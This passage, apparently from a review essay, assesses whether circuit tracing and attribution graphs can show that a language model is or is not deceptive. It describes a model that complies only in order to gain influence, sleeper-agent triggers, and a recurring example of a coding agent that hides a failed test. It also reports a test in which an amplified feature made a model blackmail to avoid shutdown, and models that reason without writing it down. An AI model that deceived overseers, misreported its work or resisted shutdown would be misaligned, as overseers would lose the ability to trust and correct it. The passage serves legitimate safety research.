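All of this assumes there is a deceptive mechanism to find. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a case where there might be very little of one. A model could behave well because it has worked out that doing what its overseers want is a good general way to gain influence, without planning to turn on them later. It needn't think about seizing power until it sees an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't plan for ending up in a jungle.

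Segerie quotes this argument, which is the most serious one against claims that deception is absent. An auditor could trace every test prompt perfectly, correctly report that no plan to deceive was active on any of them, and still be wrong about what the model would do when nobody was in charge. The argument also weakens the best reason for looking inside a model, which is that deliberately misleading people takes extra computation. That computation happens only while the model is misleading them. Hubinger's model does differ internally from an honest one, since it has a reason for obeying that the honest model lacks. But the auditor would have to recognise that reason, which may look much like ordinary helpfulness.

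Segerie also criticised the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. He thinks "Is this feature dangerous?" is a badly posed question. If a feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising dangerous guns. A model can also know about lies, or be able to lie, without lying. Danger can also come from a combination of harmless parts, or from outside the model, as when a system follows whatever instructions it finds in a book.

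This objection is strong against a list of features but weaker against a circuit, because an investigator can test whether a lying-related feature in the circuit changed an answer. That may be enough to support a claim that deception is present. Showing that it is absent would require ruling out every harmful combination of individually harmless features, in every setting where the model might run.

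In a 2023 post, Segerie called auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach". When he reviewed the post around the turn of 2025, he found that claim a little too strong, but suggested that auditing for deception *without* interpretability was currently much simpler. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he accepted that a full list of features might be achievable after all.

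He didn't accept that any of this yet supported a claim of safety. He argued that a reconstruction capturing only 65% of the variance in a model's activations would make a very poor model, and that some features may be beyond human understanding. He also gave the example of a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. He expected that a sparse autoencoder trained only on text without the trigger would show no deception feature, and suggested that someone test this prediction.

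He wrote in his review that circuit research was still focused on toy models, and that the most interesting circuit in any language model was still the one in GPT-2 small that picks out the right name at the end of a sentence. Within months, Lindsey and colleagues had traced many different behaviours in a commercial model. Their work answered that criticism, but not his objections to claims that something is absent from a model.

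Segerie's preferred alternative, monitoring what models write as they reason, has held up less well. He thought it would be easier than probing their internals, and gave about a 60% chance that advanced models would do their important thinking in fairly readable text. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Hubinger had objected at the time, in a comment on the post, that the other ways of dealing with deception were even harder than interpretability, and that a model could deceive without writing its deception down legibly. The weakness of the alternatives is a good reason to keep working on internals, but it doesn't make a circuit audit more reliable.

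Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to asking in advance what interpretability would be good for. He pointed out that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this would justify almost any research, and that people still have to compare the specific difficulties of each approach. An auditor who has to decide about a model now can't rely on a future breakthrough, though Ngo may well be right about where breakthroughs come from.

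### Whether circuits are the right level of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object more broadly to mechanistic interpretability. They think researchers should study large AI models from the top down, because these are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They also call it a mere assumption that models reason through specific processes a human could grasp.

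They also point to the size of advanced models, whose weights take up terabytes. An explanation that people can hold in their heads is more like a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If that much compression were possible without losing much, the model could presumably have been far smaller in the first place. The explanation would leave out the edge cases, where simple rules fail and many of the risks arise.

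This argument is convincing against summarising a whole model. It also weakens claims that deception is absent, because a summary would drop edge cases such as deception that appears only in rare conditions. The argument is much weaker against explaining a single answer. Only a tiny share of a transcoder's features are active on any one token, so an explanation of one answer can leave out almost all of them. The Dallas experiments also showed that at least some reasoning passes through steps that people can understand. But the same method gave satisfying insight on only a minority of prompts, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could still be right about much of the rest.

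*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* draws the opposite conclusion from the point about scale. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel, because they affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If models are similar, an auditor could check for a high-level behaviour such as deception without understanding every neuron. Perhaps only a handful of such behaviours are active on each token, which would make each one easy to check. The essay offers this as a plausible story and says that none of its stories is more than 50% likely. Both sides agree that understanding every neuron is the wrong goal, but they disagree about whether methods that start from small parts can eventually explain something like deception.

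Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is that more than a decade of work in the field has produced exciting findings that didn't last and practical returns that were "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they could hardly have been showing what the network had learned. In another case, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset.

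Circuit studies have also had mixed results. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components did less well, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

If the record is this poor, it counts against every use of circuits, including explaining a single failure. But several of the examples are weaker evidence against modern circuit work than they seem. Saliency maps and lists of sentences that activate a neuron were persuasive mainly because they looked right, whereas a circuit researcher can intervene on the model and check whether the output changes as predicted. The Chinchilla result does apply to circuits, but it mostly weakens claims that a mechanism works the same way across many prompts, so a finding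 about the original prompts could still hold.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend another way of studying a model's internals, representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped develop. It reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how one pattern leads to another. It may well be more useful in practice, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving that a model isn't deceptive. When a reader asked Nanda about simple probes of this kind, he replied that he would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models.

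### Whether anyone would be convinced

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with most of Nanda's essay but raised another problem. He was somewhat sceptical that anyone who found a deceptive AI could convince other people of it without evidence from the model's behaviour. He also didn't think interpretability would obviously help if a developer wanted to keep using a model it knew to be scheming, with safeguards in place.

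This objection applies to claims that deception is present as much as to claims that it is absent, even if the circuit finding is correct. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI tried to prove to a government that a model had sabotaged some code, using an attribution graph with a group of features labelled "deceive the overseer". Officials would have to trust the transcoder, the pruning and the people who chose the label. The company's competitors, or its own product team, would have good reasons to dispute all three.

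One reader replied that some internal evidence might be easy to appreciate. If concepts from advanced bioengineering are active inside a model while it writes a cake recipe, people will want to know why. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show how the model was using those concepts, or whether it was using them at all.

It is better to use circuits to find the kind of evidence that other people already accept. Boxo, in *Gerard Boxo's Shortform*, argues that interpretability has to produce behavioural evidence to be useful for auditing, though he doubts that it can do so better than more pragmatic techniques. Nanda makes the related point that investigators can check a hypothesis by other means even if they don't fully trust the method that suggested it. For instance, if a graph suggests that an agent hides failed tests when it thinks a deadline is close, investigators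 could vary the deadline in ordinary prompts and count how often the agent reports the failure. Officials could understand that experiment, and other researchers could repeat it, without knowing anything about transcoders.

A sceptic can always dismiss evidence from steering by saying that the investigators created the behaviour when they tampered with the model. Behavioural evidence may not be enough either. Segerie cites an argument by Shlegeris that a few examples of deception would be too messy for policymakers to act on.

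People can also be too easily convinced by interpretability research. Segerie warned in 2023 that it might create a false sense of control. His later review quotes the researcher Stephen Casper, who said that after Anthropic's work with sparse autoencoders, at least one policy memo claimed that AI safety advocates were being silly because researchers had already solved mechanistic interpretability.

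## Do circuit methods recover the mechanism the model uses?

Even Nanda's more modest hope, that circuit evidence could demonstrate misalignment, assumes that the circuit an investigator finds is the one the model used. A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the mechanism that produced them, and an intervention can change an answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If either happens often, claims that a mechanism is present are unreliable even on the prompts investigators have studied.

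### Higher scores for worse circuits

Researchers choosing among several candidate circuits tend to keep the one with the highest faithfulness, a score for how well a circuit preserves the model's output when they replace everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tested whether the most faithful circuit is the right one to keep.

The researchers used four tasks on small language models for which earlier studies had published circuits. In one, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes a year in a sentence like "The war lasted from 1741 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 41. In another, indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers added ten tasks on small, partly artificial models whose mechanisms they already knew.

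They measured each circuit in two ways. For faithfulness, they scored how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. For held-out behaviour, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, mistakes included, on 100 different prompts. On Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the completed year was later than the first. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a bigger circuit would preserve more of the model's behaviour. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the worse held-out behaviour had the higher faithfulness score.

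The first experiment used candidate circuits made by swapping some of the published circuit's edges for edges outside it, so the results can't be due to a discovery algorithm. When the missing signals were filled in with signals from other prompts, a procedure called resampling, faithfulness scores misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs in the four language-model tasks. Using zeros instead, with the same circuits and held-out results, raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is about as inaccurate as choosing at random. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the held-out prompts. But in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, zeros led to only 3.9% misrankings, compared with 33.9% for averages over many prompts.

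The second experiment compared circuits found by ACDC and three other automated methods. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The figures below are for pairs of circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Misranked with resampling | Average loss in held-out behaviour | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% |
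| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% |

The rates in the second column are less alarming in light of the losses in the third, which are for resampling. A typical misranking under resampling was between two circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour almost equally well. Some misrankings were worse, and changing the scoring formula didn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across all three kinds of replacement, three different faithfulness scores all ranked the wrong circuit higher, and in 144 of these the loss was at least five points.

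These rates concern only behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism behind them, so nobody knows how often selecting by score gives the wrong mechanism. Published circuits can also fall well short of reproducing the model's answers. On a task about completing Python documentation, the published circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of held-out prompts.

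### Context distortion

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes a better circuit's lower score to context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it. When researchers replace those signals, the circuit receives inputs it never gets in the full model, which impairs some circuits more than others.

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", and the correct answer is "yes" on half of its prompts. One component outputs "yes" when its total input exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. One part of the model sends this component 0.6 on the "yes" prompts and 0 on the others. Another part sends it 0.5 on every prompt. The total is 1.1 on the "yes" prompts and 0.5 on the others, so the model is always right.

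Circuit A contains the component and its first input but leaves out the constant 0.5. Circuit B is the same size and contains a cruder shortcut that gives the right answer on 70% of prompts without input from the rest of the model. Resampling replaces the constant with its value on another prompt, which is also 0.5, so A is right every time and scores higher than B. If the constant is replaced with zero instead, the component in A never receives more than 0.6. A then answers "no" to every prompt and is right half the time, so B scores higher, even though the model doesn't use B's shortcut.

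Resampling can cause the same problem if the outside signal varies across prompts. For example, if the signal depended on prompt length, resampling it from a longer prompt would give the component the wrong value.

To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. In each pair, the higher-scoring circuit was at least half a point worse, and the misranking also appeared on the held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside them. In 96 pairs, this gave the better circuit the higher score, and the change held up on prompts not used to choose the connections. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically one group out of 17.

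This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence about how easily researchers could correct those rankings, because the search tried up to 50 combinations for each pair. A restored signal may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself. An auditor can at least score the same candidates with several kinds of replacement and distrust any ranking that changes with the kind used.

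### Earlier warnings about faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the correct circuit depends partly on what replaces an edge's activation. They studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so the correct mechanism was known exactly. The model computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries each character's position to an attention head. Positions are the same for every prompt, so resampling the activation from another prompt preserves this information and makes the edge seem unnecessary, while replacing the activation with zeros removes the information and makes the edge essential.

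The ACDC paper had earlier tested three discovery methods on this model and a similar one. The methods used resampling, which replaces activations with those from other inputs, but the paper scored them against the edges that matter when activations are replaced with zeros. All three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the edges that matter under resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Both lists of edges are defensible, because researchers can choose whether to count working out positions as part of the task.

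They also re-examined the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had found that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but small changes in the test changed this figure greatly. The version that best matched the discoverers' description, with edges at specific positions in the sentence, had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. On some prompts, the figure reached tens of thousands of percent.

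A later paper, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), explains most of these extreme figures. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, which is sometimes close to zero. To take invented numbers, if changing the prompt shifts the full model's score by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.22, faithfulness is 1,100%, although the shifts differ by only 0.2. If the shifts are 4 and 3, faithfulness is 75%, although they differ by 1. In GPT-2 small and another small model, prompts with extreme ratios tended to be ones where the full model's effect was small, and the absolute gap was usually small too.

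So an absurd score on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit has failed on that prompt. This division doesn't explain the misrankings in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, because that study's main score doesn't use it.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score wouldn't show which mechanism the model uses if several circuits could achieve it. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data could not determine it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of neural networks can be non-identifiable. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits gave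 the right answer every time. The researchers then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit that were consistent with the activations.

Such readings can describe different procedures. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is. The two procedures agree on every input, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them.

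Intervening on the neurons didn't single out one explanation either. For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers looked for places in the network where changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in bigger networks. The median number of readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The median fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, probably because this left the network with less spare capacity. Language models have to learn far more than that, and they differ from these networks in almost every other way, so we can't infer much from these counts about how many explanations would fit a circuit in Claude or GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but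 they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

They also consider a more practical answer, that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. This is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but in an audit, two explanations could predict the same answers on every prompt tested and still differ on whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. The 85 circuits also show why sufficiency is a weak standard. Each could do the task alone, but the trained network runs all its parts together, so a circuit's ability to produce an answer doesn't show that the network used that circuit to produce it.

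### Different prompts, different circuits

A discovery method may also return different circuits when researchers repeat the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each sample. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges found in both divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap would share about 72 edges.

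Some of this variation is real. When the researchers measured the exact effects of single edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Most discovery methods instead use fast gradient estimates, which added noise. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

The method's settings also mattered. In one test on Greater-Than with a small Llama model, changing how the method combined its scores and what it substituted for missing signals produced a circuit of 10 edges instead of 28. The two circuits shared only about three edges, but the 28-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the 10-edge circuit on 20%, so neither was clearly preferable on error rate.

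This instability is a different problem from non-identifiability. More prompts or better estimates might reduce it, but no amount of data would distinguish between the two ways of computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Their measure weights every edge equally, and they say a core of the circuit might stay stable while weaker edges change. An auditor could more safely make claims about such a core than about the whole circuit.

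Wu and colleagues have since reduced the instability somewhat with CEAP, a modified version of EAP-IG. EAP-IG moves from one prompt to another in small steps, then scores each edge by multiplying the total change in its activation by the output's average sensitivity to that edge along the way. An edge's activation might change only in the second half of the path, when the output is sensitive to it only in the first half. The change then doesn't affect the output, but EAP-IG still gives the edge a substantial score. CEAP multiplies change by sensitivity at each step and adds up the results, so this edge scores zero. Circuits that CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. CEAP's circuits still differed between phrasings of the same task, and those differences matter more for claims about many prompts.

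### Interventions that open an unused pathway

Activation patching can also mislead, even though researchers change the model directly and observe what happens. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers replace one direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone.

They give the example of a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is dormant because its value is always 0. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

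With input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and with input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been replaced. The patch produces this output by turning a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into activity in the second unit, which is normally off. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores x in this direction.

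The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The IOI mechanism relies on a signal about which name came first in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search an MLP layer between the heads that send this signal and those that receive it. Earlier work had given this layer no significant role. They looked for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had been swapped. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire layer strengthened the preference by 8%.

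It is suspicious when part of a layer has a large effect and the whole layer doesn't. The researchers then removed the portion of the direction that couldn't reach the output. If the direction had carried the signal, removing this portion should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. The same search in the residual stream, which does carry the signal, found a direction whose effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect over 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

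*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defended the search method, which Geiger had helped develop. It argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit network, where a different choice of coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, such a change of coordinates would have to mix the activations of different components, so the distinction is harder to dismiss there.

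An auditor may find a direction that makes a model lie when she patches it. This experiment shows that the model can be made to lie that way. To argue that the model lied that way in the incident she is investigating, she also needs to show that the direction carried the relevant signal in the original run and that patching the whole component has a comparable effect.

### Features that are active but change nothing

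Attribution graphs use features that have been learned in advance, so researchers don't search for the direction that best changes the answer being studied. However, several features can look equally relevant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results, describes a model answering a question about the colour of grass. Two features in similar middle layers were active on the word "green", responded to similar passages and promoted similar tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other left it as "Green".

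The researchers could explain the difference by looking at which later features each feature fed into. The one that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed into features for writing colours as numerical codes on web pages.

They then tested whether this information helps in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when it was suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a larger Anthropic model, to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. On their scale, 0 means that Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions, which list the passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes, Claude scored 0.446. Adding the later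 connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small test, but the usual descriptions were only slightly better than guessing, which is a reason for caution when reading attribution graphs by their labels.

Anthropic applied the same idea to features related to desperation, in a test where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, usually recognises the situation as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. This helps researchers choose which feature to monitor, but it doesn't show that the feature would cause blackmail at its normal strength, because Anthropic had amplified it.

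### What a successful prediction establishes

Researchers usually test an attribution graph with constrained patching, which clamps the activations in the earlier layers so that a change spreads through them only by direct connections. This guarantees that the results match the graph in those layers. Suppose a graph has an edge of 1.6 from a Texas feature to a feature that promotes "Austin". If researchers switch off the Texas feature and hold everything between the two at its saved value, the input to the Austin feature must fall by 1.6, because they calculated the edge under the same conditions. If they let the layers in between recompute, another component might respond to the missing Texas feature and add 1.2 back, so that the input falls by only 0.4. The constrained check would give the same result whether or not the model compensates in this way.

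The model's answer isn't constrained in this way, so proponents of circuit analysis have a good reply to much of the criticism. They can use the graph to predict how an intervention will change the answer, then test the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result didn't depend on a faithfulness score or on having found the complete circuit. Anthropic ran a similar test on the "green" feature that had no effect on the question about grass. Its connections suggested it should matter for colour codes, so the researchers asked the model for the code for green. Suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

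Such a result is most convincing when the researchers write down the expected answer and the strength of the intervention beforehand. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many prompts or strengths the researchers tried before one worked. The prediction should also differ from what rival explanations imply, as with "Sacramento". Suppressing features for reassuring language in the coding agent that hid a failed test would be less informative, because the agent's report would probably become less reassuring whether it had concealed the failure or had never noticed it.

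An intervention can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway, as happened in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Suppressing a feature that was active in the original run is usually safer than inserting an inactive one, because it removes something the model was already computing. Even then, another feature might normally cancel its effect, so it is worth suppressing the surrounding group or component as well. If the answer changes as predicted, an investigator has good grounds for saying that the feature helped cause the original answer. Showing that a circuit is how the model does the task takes much more evidence, because a different circuit might fit the results just as well.

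## What a traced graph leaves out, and whether absence can be shown on one prompt

What an investigator can conclude from finding nothing suspicious in a graph depends on how much of the model's computation the graph contains. Take the coding agent that reports that all its tests passed when one had failed. Suppose a graph for the word "passed" contains features for test results, code and summaries, but none that anyone would call deceptive. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or it may have chosen to conceal the failure in one of several parts of the computation that the graph doesn't cover.

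### Error nodes

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back past it. If the agent's concealment depended on a concept the transcoder has no feature for, the graph might show an error node contributing to "passed" but not what led to it.

Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, with the spelling and capitals scrambled, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had set off the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a problem for auditors, since the prompts on which a model misbehaves may well be unusual too.

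The error is also larger in some layers than in others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. When they gave every layer the same number of active features, the transcoder failed to capture 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers' MLP outputs, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder use more of its active features in the layers that were harder to reconstruct improved those figures by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues find that the more abstract features are common in middle layers. A concept like "the user won't check this" may therefore be represented in the layers that the transcoder reconstructs worst.

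### Completeness and replacement scores

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph they can read. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Both run from 0 to 1.

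The replacement score is usually much lower because losses accumulate. If 90% of the influence at every step comes from readable nodes, about 59% (0.9⁵) is left after five steps.

| Source | Transcoder | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer | One example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | One per layer | Same example | 0.78 | 0.37 |
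| Zhuo and colleagues | Cross-layer, new method | Average of 100 | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Cross-layer, standard method | Average of 100 | 0.897 | 0.589 |

Even with the best transcoder in the table, nearly 40% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, with a fairly rare word that hadn't appeared earlier in the text. Their averages may therefore not hold for the prompts an auditor cares about.

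The unread part of a graph can matter even when the score is high, because the scores add up influence whether it pushed for or against the answer. Suppose readable features push the agent towards an honest report with a strength of 5.0 and towards a false one with 4.6, and an error node adds 0.6 towards the false report. Readable features supply 9.6 of the 10.2 units of influence, or 94%. Yet the error node changes the outcome from an honest report, which would have won by 0.4, to a false one, which wins by 0.2.

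The scores also don't measure how well the replacement model works when researchers run it on its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats these as separate questions, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In the joint report by five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues describe training a GPT-2 transcoder further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's more closely. The gap between the predictions shrank by more than a third, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

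### Where the model looked, but not why

A graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can show which earlier words the model took information from but not why it attended to them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. This is correct but almost useless, because it leaves out how the model picked out that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but left out how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The researchers found many similar cases.

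In the coding agent's case, the log might contain nine passed tests and one failure. The graph might correctly trace "passed" to a line reporting a pass. If the agent concealed the failure by turning its attention away from the line reporting it, no node would represent this shift, and both scores could still be high. The usual follow-up experiments might miss it too, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed when they suppressed features.

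Anthropic has since filled part of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head gives to a pair of positions before it turns its scores into attention weights. The score is a product of the vectors at the two positions, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

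score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ + remainder

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at an earlier position, and wᵢⱼ is the head's fixed weight for that pair. The remainder contains bias terms and the part of each vector that the features don't capture. Researchers can list the pairs that contributed most.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads that fetched the answer responded to features for "correct answer" on the correct option. This improved on the first graph, but error nodes again prevented the researchers from tracing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

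Another of their examples is closer to what an auditor would look for, because a model that lies presumably needs to make similar judgements about what is true. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. The features on "banana" that fed into the two answers didn't explain the difference. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The model told truth from falsehood largely through its attention here, so a graph with fixed attention would have left out the crucial step.

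The new method also has gaps. A head's attention weights depend on the relative scores of all positions, so explaining why the agent ignored the failed test requires examining what lowered the attention score at the failed test. Kamath and colleagues can compute these inhibitory effects but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer exact even under frozen conditions.

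A head can also follow a rule that nobody would guess from the examples. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The attention patterns and feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but a test of each year showed strong attention only up to 1986. That limit is probably harmless, but a deceptive mechanism that acts only under certain conditions could escape notice in the same way.

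Other papers also address attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces which earlier components caused a head to attend where it did on a single prompt. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models to use fewer attention components, because dozens of them can affect one edge. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs of a chess-playing model with readable features, although these capture less of the attention output in the middle layers. But fixed attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, leaves out the causes of attention for the same practical reasons as earlier work on language models.

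### Features that were off, cut or split

A graph normally includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents facts about someone, the investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out.

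An agent could easily conceal a failed test if something suppressed the features that would normally make it mention the failure. The graph would then contain ordinary features for writing a summary and no sign of what was missing. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues lists this as an open problem, since a graph explains why a model acted as it did but not why it didn't act differently.

Ameisen and colleagues found the silent features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An auditor could likewise compare the false report with a similar case where the agent reported the failure, then add the features that were active only in the honest case to the graph. This works only if the auditor can find such a case and suspects that something is missing.

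Pruning can also hide a step. On one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, with the removed nodes counted as errors. A milder setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. A deceptive step spread over 50 features, each with 0.4% of the influence, would account for 20% of the influence, and the default setting could remove all of it. This omission is the easiest to fix because the auditor can search the unpruned graph for particular features, but the auditor has to know which features to look for.

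The features that remain may also be too narrow to recognise. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. "Deceiving the overseer" could similarly be split into many features with labels like "reassuring phrases in code reviews". Grouping the features by hand would help only if the investigator noticed what they had in common. A smaller transcoder might have broader features, but it would leave more of the computation in the error nodes.

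Labels can be wrong even when the subject is simple. The same researchers misread some features for adding numbers until they checked them against every two-digit sum. They mistook a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't check a label for deception in this way because nobody can list every possible case of deception.

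A transcoder can also replace the model's steps with different ones. In one graph, a cross-layer transcoder reduced a long chain of Copenhagen features to a few features in the first layer. A transcoder with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another along the chain. If the model uses this reinforcement, the simpler graph leaves it out, and the reconstruction error can still be low.

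### A quarter of the prompts and half of the poems

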